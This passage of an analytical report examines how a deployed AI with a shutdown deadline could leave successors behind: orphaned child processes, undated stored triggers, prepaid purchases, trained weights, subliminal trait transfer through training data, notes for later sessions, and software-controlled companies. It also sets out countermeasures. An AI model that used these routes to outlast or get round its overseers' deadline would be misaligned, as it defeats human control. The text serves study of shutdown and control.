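The second helper might try to avoid the check by leaving the museum's link off its chain. Whoever delegates a permission therefore signs the link, including the time and the time to live, so the system can detect any alteration. Because links are signed, if the museum gives the AI new permissions on Monday, a helper that still holds Friday's chain can't use them until somebody delegates to it again.

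Each permission has its own time to live. This could help with a difficulty in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, where an assistant whose timer has run out can't pass a stop request on to its sub-agents. The museum could let the AI's permission to buy advertising expire at 18:00 and its permission to stop its sub-agents expire at 20:00.

Tallam has tested only the core that makes these decisions. It narrowed permissions correctly on every trial and took a few microseconds per decision. The full architecture still needs a test with live agents, and Tallam supports its guarantees with structural arguments rather than formal proofs. The architecture controls only the actions that pass through it. A helper without permissions can keep computing all weekend, and one that has opened an account elsewhere can use it without going through the museum's chain.

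### Process trees and orphans

Operating systems keep their own record of what created what. They treat every running program as a *process* with a number and a parent, and Ke (2026), in *Quine*, runs each AI agent as an ordinary process. Quine follows POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, and gives an agent three ways to change what is running:

- *spawn* creates a child process with a new number and its own task;
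- *continue* replaces the program inside the current process with a fresh one, which keeps the number, the parent and the open files but starts with an empty memory;
- *exit* ends the process and tells its parent whether it succeeded.

In one trial, an agent had only eight turns to search 1,000 files. It spawned ten workers, and some of those spawned another 25 in total, making 36 agents on three levels. In another trial, an agent with a very long text to read replaced itself nine times with a new program that continued the work. Before each replacement, it saved notes in *environment variables*, which are short pieces of text that the new program can still read.

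Suppose the museum sets a timer that kills the AI's process at 18:00. The timer still works after the AI has continued itself nine times, and would work even if the AI had replaced itself with a different program, which Ke also allows, because the process number stays the same. But the timer has no effect on a child the AI has spawned, even an exact copy, because the child has a different number. The museum could put the date in an environment variable, which every child inherits, but a child can change its own copy. A limit on processor time is no safer, because on Unix-like systems a child inherits its parent's limit but its count of time used starts from zero, as it did for the copies with 24 hours each.

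A child process can also outlive its parent. Ke lists child processes among the things that a process releases when it exits, if it isn't waiting for them. "Releases" must mean that the parent lets go of them, since under POSIX the end of a process does not directly end its children. The system gives these *orphans* a new parent, usually the first process started at boot, and they keep running. This is useful to people who start a long job and then log out. However, the process tree no longer shows the AI as the parent, so an inspector who looks at it on Saturday sees programs that the system seems to have started.

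Suppose the museum's AI is supervising six subagents, each of which writes to a different group of newspapers. At 18:00 a technician kills the supervisor and goes home. The subagents continue with their last instructions, but nothing now reads their reports, notices that two of them are writing to the same editor, or passes on a request to stop. The museum now has less control than before the supervisor was killed. The technician should have stopped the subagents first, or stopped everything at once. On Linux, an operator can stop everything at once if the AI was started in a *control group*, which keeps all its descendant processes together, including those whose parent has been killed, unless something moves them out.

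A control group works only on the museum's own computer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who can control the agents. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them by itself. An organisation that shares an environment with others has to rely on rules they have all agreed to. On the open internet there may be no central authority. If one of the six subagents runs on a newspaper's platform, the museum has to ask the newspaper to stop it.

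### Structured concurrency

Within a single program, programmers can prevent orphans with *structured concurrency*. A task can start only inside a marked block, and the block can't finish until every task started in it has finished. If the block has a deadline, it cancels any remaining tasks when the deadline passes, waits for them to stop, and then ends. The museum's AI would run in a block with a deadline of Friday 18:00, and its subagents would run in blocks nested inside that one. A task inside several blocks has to stop at the earliest of their deadlines, just as Tallam's chain of permissions expires as soon as one of its links does. JAZ's nested handovers have a similar structure, because each agent waits for the one it started.

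Without the deadline, structured concurrency would keep the AI running until its slowest subagent had finished. Even with a deadline, cancellation usually takes effect only when a task checks for it, so one task that never checks can keep the whole block open past 18:00. Somebody then has to kill the process from outside.

Some versions let a task start another task in an outer block if the programmer has given it access. For example, a subagent that must stop at noon on Friday could start a helper in the AI's block, where it could run until 18:00. This breaks the inheritance rule between the subagent and its helper, but nothing outlasts the AI. That is probably good enough for the museum, which set a deadline for the AI and not for each of its parts.

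Structured concurrency covers only tasks started through a block. An AI that can run commands can also start a separate process outside any block, or schedule a command to run later.

### Limits in a deployed tool

On 12 November 2026, according to Soldani, Claude Code by default let 20 subagents run at once and let them nest three layers deep, after which it withheld the tool for starting more. For larger jobs, the model wrote a script called a *workflow* to coordinate the subagents. A workflow could run 1,000 agents in total and 16 at once by default, or up to 256 at once if the user changed the setting. Some forks and resumed subagents could exceed the limit of 20, and Claude Code didn't enforce that limit in a mode called *ultracode*, which planned a workflow for every substantial task.

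These limits control how many subagents can run and how deeply they nest, but not when they finish, so twenty subagents could run for a minute or a week. The limit on nesting would have stopped the chain of handovers in JAZ long before the sixty-ninth, because each new agent was one level deeper than the last. But it wouldn't stop an agent that kept replacing itself, as in Quine, because the agent's depth never changes.

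Tasks can also keep running when a user may think they have stopped. If an organisation turns workflows off, any that are already running continue. A user can move a session into the background, where its repeating tasks continue without a window. If she later reconnects and presses Ctrl+C twice, she only disconnects from the session, and the tasks keep running.

### Stored triggers

At 18:00 on Friday, the museum's advertising script isn't running, and a complete list of processes shows nothing that belongs to the AI. At 9:00 on Saturday, the computer's scheduler reads an entry that the AI wrote on Wednesday and starts the script. This entry is a *stored trigger*, an instruction to start something at a certain time or when a certain event happens. The script may be too simple to count as an agent, but a stored trigger can start something much more capable. Ke points out that cron, the usual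 scheduler on Unix-like systems, can start a Quine agent as easily as any other program.

Claude Code has three kinds of stored trigger. A repeating task within a session runs only while Claude Code is open. It runs one last time seven days after its creation and then expires, so a task that the AI creates at 17:00 on Friday can last until the following Friday. A desktop task needs the computer to be awake and the app open. A *cloud routine* needs neither, because it runs on Anthropic's computers or on the organisation's own servers. If its connection to the code-hosting site GitHub lapses, it skips runs for up to 72 hours and then turns off.

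A desktop task can run after the deadline even if the AI scheduled it for an earlier time. If the computer is asleep for one or more scheduled runs, the app makes a single catch-up run when the computer wakes, for the most recent run missed in the past seven days. For example, if the AI schedules an advertisement purchase for 17:00 on Friday, an hour before its deadline, and the computer is asleep until Saturday morning, the purchase happens on Saturday. Soldani recommends putting a time check in the task's instructions.

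Cloud routines pose a different problem because they don't need a schedule. A routine can start when another program sends it a request or when somebody changes something in a GitHub project. A technician who searched for triggers dated after Friday 18:00 would miss such a routine because its trigger has no date.

### Three rules for the daily advertisement

The museum could apply its deadline to running processes, to stored triggers, or to the permissions that both of them need.

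A rule that none of the AI's processes may be running at 18:00 doesn't cover the advertising script, because the script isn't running then. It runs for perhaps a minute on Saturday morning. The museum could extend the rule to any later process that the AI caused to start. But the system records the scheduler as the script's parent process, so the inspector has to find out who wrote the schedule entry to connect the script with the AI.

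If the rule instead forbids the AI to leave any trigger that could fire after 18:00, the museum can stop the script before it buys anything. At 18:00 the technician lists the scheduled tasks, including those without dates, and deletes every one that the AI's account created. This also prevents a copy that stops at 18:00 from restarting from its files on Saturday through the scheduler.

But the same rule would forbid a task that the AI had scheduled for 18:05 to stop any leftover subagents, even though that task would help the museum enforce the deadline. The museum could avoid this conflict by scheduling the task itself. A more serious problem is that triggers can be on other people's computers. If on Thursday the AI tells a newspaper to print one advertisement a day until further notice, the newspaper's system repeats the order, and nothing appears in the museum's schedule.

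With a rule about permissions, the technician doesn't have to find the script. When it tries to pay at 9:00 on Saturday, the payment system rejects the payment because the AI's permission expired at 18:00 on Friday. Nobody has to decide whether the script is an agent or trace who scheduled it. But this works only if the script uses a permission that came from the AI. If it logs in with the museum's general password, it can still buy the advertisement. Current tools make this mistake easy, because a cloud routine acts through its owner's accounts and, by default, can use every service the owner has connected. The museum would have to give the AI its own card and passwords, and keep it from storing anyone else's.

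The three rules give different results for different ways of arranging the advertisement:

| Arrangement | Rule on running processes | Rule on stored triggers | Rule on permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subagent stays on and buys it each morning with the AI's card | Stops it | No effect | It runs but can't pay |
| The museum's scheduler starts a script that uses the AI's card | No effect | Stops it | It runs but can't pay |
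| The same script uses the museum's general password | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| The newspaper repeats a daily order and charges the AI's card | No effect | No effect, unless the museum can see the newspaper's system | The charge fails |
| The AI pays for the whole week on Thursday | No effect | No effect | No effect |

None of the rules affects the last arrangement, even though readers see the same advertisements as in the others. It resembles the posters, since the AI spent the money before its deadline and nothing it left behind can make another purchase. A museum that objects to a week of advertisements paid for in advance needs a spending limit as well as a deadline.

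The permissions rule covers more arrangements that spend money after the deadline than either of the other two rules, but it leaves the script in place. The language-model script might get around the refusal, and even the fixed script could start working again if, for example, the museum gives the AI a new assignment on Monday and reactivates the same card. So the museum still has to delete the old triggers or issue a new card for each assignment.

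## Trained models, training data and notes for later systems

On Thursday the museum's AI trains a small model to answer visitors' questions and saves its *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds, in a file. The file does nothing until somebody loads it into a program and runs it. At 18:00 on Friday, a technician who looks for running processes and scheduled tasks finds neither, but on Saturday morning an employee could have the model running within a minute.

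### When a file of weights becomes a successor

Suppose the AI finishes training the model at 16:00 on Friday and uploads the file to the museum's web server at 17:00, and an employee switches the model on at 9:00 on Saturday. The museum could date the model's creation from any of these events.

If training creates the successor, the AI is in breach at 16:00. The file has no end date, so its deadline D is infinite, even if nobody ever runs the model. The AI would have to delete the file by Friday evening, so the visitors who come on Monday would never use it. If release creates the successor, the AI can leave the file in a shared folder and let the employee upload it. If first use creates the successor, the employee is the creator, and the AI can leave behind any number of finished models as long as it doesn't start them or write a stored trigger that starts them.

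The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives it its general abilities. Under EU law, a company becomes the model's "provider" later, when it places the model on the EU market, for example by offering it for download or building it into a chatbot.

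A deadline could be split in the same way. The museum would record the AI as the model's creator if the AI trained it, but would treat the deadline as breached only if the model ran after Friday without a person's fresh authorisation. The file could then stay on the server. The employee's click on Saturday would count as authorisation if she knew what she was starting and was entitled to start it. The weights can't check the date, so the museum would have to build the check into the program that loads them. Anyone who copied the file could still load it with another program.

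### Grades of contribution

The AI may also do only part of the work on a model. Its possible contributions differ in how much of the finished model's behaviour they settle:

| What the AI does | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Trains a model from scratch, choosing the data and the objective | Nearly everything the model learns |
| *Fine-tunes* an existing model, by training it further on a narrower task | The new behaviour, while most abilities come from the original |
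| *Distils* itself, by training a smaller model to imitate its answers | Much of how the smaller model answers |
| Produces training data for a model that the museum trains | What the data teaches |
| Writes training code to someone else's specification | Little, unless the code sets the objective |
| Leaves notes for a later system | Nothing in the weights, but perhaps what the system does next |

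With fine-tuning, the museum may not have to decide who created the whole model. A common method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a correction to add to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

A and B are narrow tables of numbers, the *rank* r is their width, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 contains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. If the museum stores the correction in a separate file, it can delete that file at 18:00 on Friday and continue using the original model. The deadline then applies only to what the AI contributed, so a long-lived system that the AI once improved can keep running. Similarly, when a company becomes a provider by modifying a model, the European Commission limits its duties to the modification.

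This solution doesn't work if the AI retrained all the weights, because there is no separate part to delete. It doesn't work for training data either, because deleting the data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### Subliminal learning

The museum may not be able to tell whether training data is safe by having somebody read it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with the trait.

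The experiment uses a *teacher* model that produces data and a *student* model that learns from it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría replicated it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, actor or politician and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. From 30,000 replies, they discarded any that weren't properly formatted lists of numbers, kept 10,000, and fine-tuned a student on those. A control student learned from numbers produced by a teacher without the instruction. They then asked both students about their favourites.

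With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the student of the Trump-loving teacher mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Reading the numbers would not have revealed the difference. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's numbers from the control numbers scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

The effect varies widely. In the same model, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further kinds of task, but in text summarisation, a preference for whales transferred almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

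Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, every student shared its teacher's base model, so the replication doesn't test this condition. If the condition holds generally, the museum can take the simple precaution of training its visitor model from a different base than the AI's own. The visitor model will then learn from the AI's sample answers only what they visibly contain.

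Critics doubt how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it rises and then falls as the rank of the correction increases, and disappears when training updates all the student's weights. It also depends on the system prompt. When the teacher favored wolves, the student named them in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% without it, compared with 9% before any training.

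Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) agree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the effect is usually absent when all the weights are free to change. But they also produced it without LoRA, by penalising large changes to the model, which suggests that any restriction on how much the student can change causes the effect. When the student can change only a little, taking on the teacher's preference may be the easiest way to imitate the teacher's numbers. The criticism therefore limits the finding, but the finding is still relevant because many people fine-tune with LoRA to save money, and a museum probably would too.

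Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for one animal paraphrased existing texts. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal.

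A preference for wolves is much simpler than a disposition to keep working after a deadline. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method, instructing the teacher, produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for a bias that linked several ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans". An attitude to deadlines is probably closer to that kind of bias. But the paper also proposes a stronger method, which may overcome this failure.

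An AI that wanted to pass on such an attitude would do better to write sample answers in which the model carries on after somebody tells it to stop, but a careful reader would notice these. To catch hidden transfer, the museum would have to test the finished model, for instance by telling it to stop and comparing its behaviour with that of a control model. Testing also matters because a teacher can pass on the attitude without intending to, and a rule that looked only at the AI's intentions would miss this.

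### The creator's own alignment problem

Thornley expects an AI that accepts shutdown to have difficulty training a successor that resists shutdown, a point he credits to the law professor Peter Salib (2024). Training might change the successor's goals along with its attitude to shutdown, so the AI would face the same *alignment problem* as people do, that of making a capable system pursue the goals its maker intends. If the AI fails, it will have built a capable agent that works against it.

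The subliminal learning experiments support part of this argument, since training on narrow data had unintended effects. When van der Weijden and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on numbers generated by animal-loving teachers, the share of answers that properly named one animal fell from about 99% to about 50%. Students of politician-loving teachers became less likely to refuse questions about politicians. An AI that tried to remove a single trait from its successor would risk similar side effects.

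But the risk that a successor will fail deters the AI only if the AI cares about the failure. If the museum's AI plans only as far as Monday, it has no reason to care that the model it trained might start working against it in March. So Salib's point gives the least protection against AIs with short planning horizons, although such AIs also have less reason to want a successor. The point is weaker still when the successor's task is narrow, because a model that answers questions about opening hours can be useful to the AI without sharing all its goals.

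The argument also doesn't help when the deadline is only in the AI's instructions, because the AI can start a perfect copy of itself, leave the date out of the copy's instructions, and have no alignment problem to solve.

AIs may also become better at solving the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on its model Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. This is only limited evidence that an AI could align a successor, because people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't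 carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Thornley hopes people would notice an AI training a different kind of agent, but how easily they could do so depends on where it happens. A training run in a museum would be unusual enough to attract attention. It would be much less noticeable at a company that develops AI, where training models is ordinary work and AIs already do much of it.

### AI's share in building AI

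The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's measurements of its own work. The company reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and reports that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from its own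 records, including workplace messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work has its own risks.

Even if these figures are too high, an inheritance rule that counted every contribution would make the next Claude a successor of every Claude session that had written a line of its training code. The next Claude would then have to stop by the earliest of those sessions' deadlines.

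According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Under the rule, if one of them had to finish a correction to the training code by 18:00 on a Tuesday, the next model would also have to stop by then, probably months before anyone had finished training it. Anthropic would have to stop using Claude to develop models, stop setting deadlines for it, or ignore the rule.

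The museum could avoid this result by counting only AIs that led the work, but the index is poorly suited to identifying them because it measures a share of tasks, and some tasks shape a model far more than others. An AI might write nearly all the code that moves data between computers and barely influence how the finished model behaves. Another might do 1% of the work by writing the rules that reward or penalise the model's answers in training. If those rules rewarded answers that kept a task going after a stop request, the second AI would have a much better claim to be the creator.

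### The European compute threshold

Regulators have already had to decide when a changed model is new enough to make somebody else responsible for it. The European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires:

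compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and adds that most fine-tuning falls below it. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the systemic-risk category and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and courts may interpret the law differently.

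A threshold like this has a real advantage for a deadline, because an AI could calculate before it started whether its work would create a successor. But the threshold is far too high to catch changes of behaviour. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 1.54 billion parameters that learned from 18 trillion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads. Its training compute is roughly

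6 × (1.54 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.66 × 10²³ operations.

Since compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a modifier would have to train the model on more than 6 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, as in the subliminal learning experiments, would use 10 million tokens if each example had 100 tokens and was repeated ten times. That is 600,000 times below the threshold, yet a dataset of 10,000 examples was enough to make another model talk about Trump.

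The rule also depends on who makes the change. When the original provider develops its model further, the European Commission considers the result the same model, however much computing the provider uses. Suppose an AI with a Friday deadline works for that provider and retrains a model that has no deadline. By this standard, the AI has not created a new model, even though the retrained model can run indefinitely.

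Counting compute leaves out most of the smaller contributions. For models outside the systemic-risk category, the European Commission counts only the computing that directly updates the parameters. For models in that category, it also counts the computing that produced private training data, including discarded samples. It doesn't require providers to count the production of publicly accessible data, the training of the parent model in distillation, or experiments that help only through what people learn from them. If the museum's AI published its sample answers and somebody trained a model on them, the AI's contribution would count as zero. These omissions make sense for the Commission's purpose of deciding which companies must document and assess a model, but they would be serious gaps in a rule about deadlines.

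### Notes and memory files

An AI can influence a later system through notes, without training it. At 17:50 on Friday, the museum's AI saves a file listing the editors it has written to, the advertisements that sold the most tickets and the schools that haven't replied. On Monday, the museum starts a new session of the same model to plan its next exhibition and gives it access to the folder containing the file. The AI that saved the file neither trained nor started the new session, but the new session may act on whatever it reads there.

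If reading a note made the new session a successor, the session would be bound by a deadline of the previous Friday, which had passed before it began. That rule would forbid an ordinary part of the work. The agents in the supervision experiment at Anthropic, for example, shared their findings with one another as they worked. But if notes never count, the AI can write out its whole plan, add an instruction to carry on, and wait for somebody to start a session that reads it.

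The museum might allow notes to contain information, such as "Greenhill School hasn't replied", but not instructions, such as "Call Greenhill School again". A session whose task is to attract school visits would probably call after reading either one. The source of the session's task and deadline matters more. If someone has asked it to plan the next exhibition by Wednesday, it can learn from the note what an earlier session wanted, but the note can't add to its task or extend its deadline. If that person writes only "continue where you left off", the note becomes the task. They have then authorised a plan that the old AI wrote, so they should read the note first.

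A note can also change how a trained model behaves. In one of the wolf experiments by Nief and colleagues, the student was trained with standing instructions that identified it as ChatGPT. After training, it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with those instructions and in 0.9% with Qwen's usual ones. An inspector who tested this student only with the usual instructions would have found nothing wrong. If the museum's AI leaves both a model and a file of notes for it to read, the museum has to test the model with the notes loaded.

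## People, organisations and standing incentives

A technician can delete a program, a scheduled task or a file of weights at 18:00 on Friday, but that won't stop the employee whom the museum's AI asked to keep phoning schools, the staff of the promotion company it founded, or the strangers competing for its prize. These people have their own reasons for working over the weekend, and some have contracts. To apply the inheritance rule to them, the museum has to decide how much of Saturday's work is still the AI's, and how much of that the museum can end without wronging anyone.

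### The hobby club

Holtman raises the problem using a hobby club in his car factory example. The AI that runs the factory founds and subsidises a club where people meet to have fun and build petrol engines, which go into the AI's cars. Then the public decides against petrol cars and presses the button.

The AI will probably stop paying the subsidy. Holtman asks whether it also has the right to disband the club and, if so, whether it must stop the members from starting another one with their own money.

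If the AI leaves the club alone, a workshop it founded goes on making petrol engines after the button press. If it disbands the club, it takes away something the members value and has to act against people in order to shut down. A duty to prevent a new club would be worse still, because the AI would have to watch the former members indefinitely and could never shut down.

### Property as the boundary

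Holtman suggests separating the AI's sphere from other people's, with property rights as a possible starting point. "Stopping" would then mean reducing certain physical quantities, such as motion and the speed of some energy conversion processes, in the parts of the world the AI owns. He mentions this only as a direction for further work.

The idea works well for the club because nobody has to decide whether a club is an agent or who created it. Suppose the AI owns the workshop and the members own their tools. The workshop's machines stop, the members take their tools home, and a new club in somebody's garage isn't the AI's concern.

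But the AI can move things across the boundary. At 17:00 on Friday it gives the club the workshop and a year's subsidy, and by 18:00 it owns nothing there. Bankruptcy law deals with debtors who similarly give away their possessions before creditors can reach them. In the United States, a trustee can generally undo a transfer from the previous two years if the debtor made it to frustrate his creditors, or if he was insolvent and got much less than the property was worth, whatever his motive. The museum could likewise reclaim anything its AI had given away in its last week without getting fair value in return. It would recover the year's subsidy but not the printer's fee, because it got posters for that.

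Ownership is also an awkward test for software, which can't legally own anything. The museum owns everything its AI uses, so a boundary based on legal title would include either nothing or the whole museum. The boundary would have to be based on what the museum had let the AI use, such as the advertising budget and the email account.

Some things have no owner. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) concerned programs that mix people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Their developers had given up the power to change them, and nobody could stop anyone else from using them. A US appeals court held that the programs weren't property, so the Treasury couldn't block them under a law that covers property. An AI that left its work to such a program would put that work outside everybody's boundary.

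Reducing activity isn't always safe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous activities, gives the example of a chemical plant where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check, so an abrupt halt can release toxic gas. An AI that owned the plant would have to shut it down in a set order, even if that took longer.

### Orders, requests and advice

The museum employee is a simpler case than the club because she works alone and already has an employer. How the deadline applies to her depends on how the AI got her to phone the schools. Thomas Hobbes drew part of this distinction in *Leviathan* (1651) when he separated commands, for which the speaker gives no reason beyond his own will, from counsel, which he argues for by its benefit to the hearer. A request falls in between, since the speaker's wish is the reason but the hearer may refuse.

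| What the AI tells her on Friday | Why she would phone on Saturday | What ends at 18:00 |
|---|---|---|
| *Order:* phone the twelve remaining schools tomorrow | The museum told her to follow the AI's instructions | Her duty to obey the order |
| *Request:* please phone them if you have time | She is willing to help | Only permissions that came with the request |
| *Advice:* schools that get a second call book more often | She wants the exhibition to succeed | Nothing |

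The table is based on the assumption that the deadline ends the authority the AI lent her but doesn't bind her personally. A personal restriction would have strange results. She couldn't phone schools about the exhibition on Saturday, while a colleague who had never heard from the AI could. The AI could even silence an employee it found inconvenient by sending him a request on Friday afternoon.

If the authority is all that ends, she can still phone on Saturday on her own initiative or because her manager has told her to. But she can't spend the AI's budget or promise a discount that only the AI had approved. Her manager can renew the order in a minute, and it then becomes the manager's order.

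This works only if she knows that the order has lapsed. Forty employees with detailed instructions may carry on all weekend because nobody has told them to stop. The AI can't tell them after 18:00, so it needs to include a stopping point in its instructions. Perez describes a similar old railway rule. A driver who ran over a detonator, a small explosive charge clipped to the rail as a warning, had to stop and then proceed cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, he had to treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. The AI could similarly tell the employee to stop phoning at 18:00 on Friday unless a person had asked her to continue.

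### Working for an AI by the hour

AIs already direct people on a small scale. In Project Vend, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, a version of its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic gave Claude an email tool for requesting physical labour, and employees of its partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, came in occasionally to restock the shop. Anthropic told Claude in its standing instructions that the employees charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free.

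An arrangement like this is more like buying a service than giving an order. The people who restocked the shop worked for Andon Labs, and the AI could ask for their time but wasn't their employer. People also influenced the AI. Anthropic staff goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It would be odd to call people like these the AI's successors.

But paid labour exposes a weakness in the view that only authority ends. Suppose the museum's AI books a contractor on Friday afternoon for ten hours of leafleting over the weekend. The AI had authority when it made the booking, and the contractor expects to be paid. The museum probably couldn't refuse by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about a refund, and rejected the suggestion that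 the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So the AI can buy human work that continues past its deadline, just as it can pay for a week of advertisements in advance. To prevent this, the museum has to limit what the AI can commit it to, for example by requiring a person's signature on any booking that runs past Friday 18:00.

It matters whether the AI pays for one finished job or gives someone a continuing assignment. A request to restock the fridge on Saturday ends when the fridge is full, but a request to keep the fridge full has no end, and the worker has to judge each day what it requires.

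In Project Vend's second phase, some instructions passed through more than one AI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic put an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash above the AI shopkeeper to define business goals and approve strategies, with chat channels linking the AIs to human staff. If Seymour Cash had to stop on Friday and the shopkeeper didn't, a worker on Saturday would be taking instructions from the shopkeeper in pursuit of goals set by an AI that had stopped. The work could go on if the shopkeeper's authority came from Anthropic, but authority that came from Seymour Cash would lapse when Seymour Cash's own did, as in a chain of expiring permissions.

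### Companies that software controls

A company can outlast everyone who works for it. It can also own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. An AI has none of these legal powers, because no legal system treats AIs as persons the way it treats companies.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could get most of the same powers by controlling a company. He used the *limited liability company* (LLC), an American form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves. His method has four steps:

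1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person transfers to the company whatever the program needs, such as computers and money.
4. The person resigns as a member.

This leaves a company with no human owners that has to act on a program's decisions. However, under the model statute Bayern relied on, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule because it isn't on the statute's list of provisions that an agreement can't change. He also suggested that two such companies could own each other, so that neither would be without a member.

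Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the legal argument and thought it applied much more widely. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that software could control most kinds of company in most countries. He thought governments would find this hard to prevent because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, companies can move to jurisdictions with laxer rules, and jurisdictions that earn registration fees have a reason to keep their rules lax. He expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, because punishment doesn't deter a company that no person controls.

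The lawyer Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would read the statute as Bayern does, because its drafters probably did not mean to allow companies without people. In practice, an American company needs a tax number for most business, and since 2019 the tax authority has required applicants to name an individual as the responsible party. Banks also want to know who their customers are. An AI could pay someone to lend a name, so these requirements make the scheme harder but don't rule it out.

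The law currently varies by jurisdiction. In Delaware, where many American companies register, an LLC with no members dissolves unless somebody takes the last member's place, and a corporation's directors must be human. A British company needs at least one human director. Since 2021, Wyoming has let the members of certain LLCs leave part of the management to a program on a blockchain, though such a company dissolves if it does nothing for a year. In 2024, Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, but that doesn't obviously affect Bayern's scheme, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only makes its decisions. A 2021 federal law would have required most small companies to report who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. No court seems to have ruled on a company that has no members and is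 controlled by software.

Under the inheritance rule, a program that runs such a company is an ordinary successor if the museum's AI started the program. The company makes the program harder to stop, because once the company owns the computer the program runs on, the museum has no right to switch that computer off. A boundary based on property, which was meant to protect the hobby club from the AI, would then prevent the museum from shutting down the AI's successor.

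The promotion company in the museum example has human staff, but its founder can at least give it an end date. Delaware law lets a corporation's founders limit its duration in its charter, so the AI could have a lawyer write in Friday at 18:00. The dissolved company would still exist for three years so that it could settle its debts, answer lawsuits and close its business, but it couldn't start new business. The museum could adopt the same standard and let the staff spend Saturday paying the printer and cancelling bookings, but not looking for more publicity.

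### Prizes, subsidies and self-executing contracts

The AI can set up a *standing incentive* without any staff. If it offers a £1,000 prize to whoever brings the most visitors on Monday, it doesn't choose the competitors, instruct them or even learn their names. On the ordinary reading of the inheritance rule, the prize isn't an agent because it never adapts, and the competitors aren't successors because the AI didn't create them. Yet the arrangement as a whole adapts well, since a competitor whose outdoor event is spoiled by rain will move it indoors.

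It also adapts when somebody drops out, as a standard economic model of contests shows. Suppose each competitor's chance of winning equals her share of the total effort, and n equally able people compete for a prize P. Each maximises her expected winnings minus the cost of her effort, which leads her to spend

x = P(n − 1)/n².

With five competitors and a prize of £1,000, each puts in £160 worth of effort, for a total of £800. If the museum persuades one to stop, the other four raise their effort to £187.50 each, so losing a fifth of the competitors reduces the total by only about 6%, to £750. The museum has to withdraw the prize to stop the other four.

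A subsidy works the same way but pays everyone who qualifies. If the AI sets aside £6,000 and offers schools £2 for each pupil who visits, the money covers 3,000 pupils and runs out sooner if the offer is popular. An endowment can last indefinitely. A fund of £100,000 that earns 4% a year can pay a £4,000 prize every year without shrinking.

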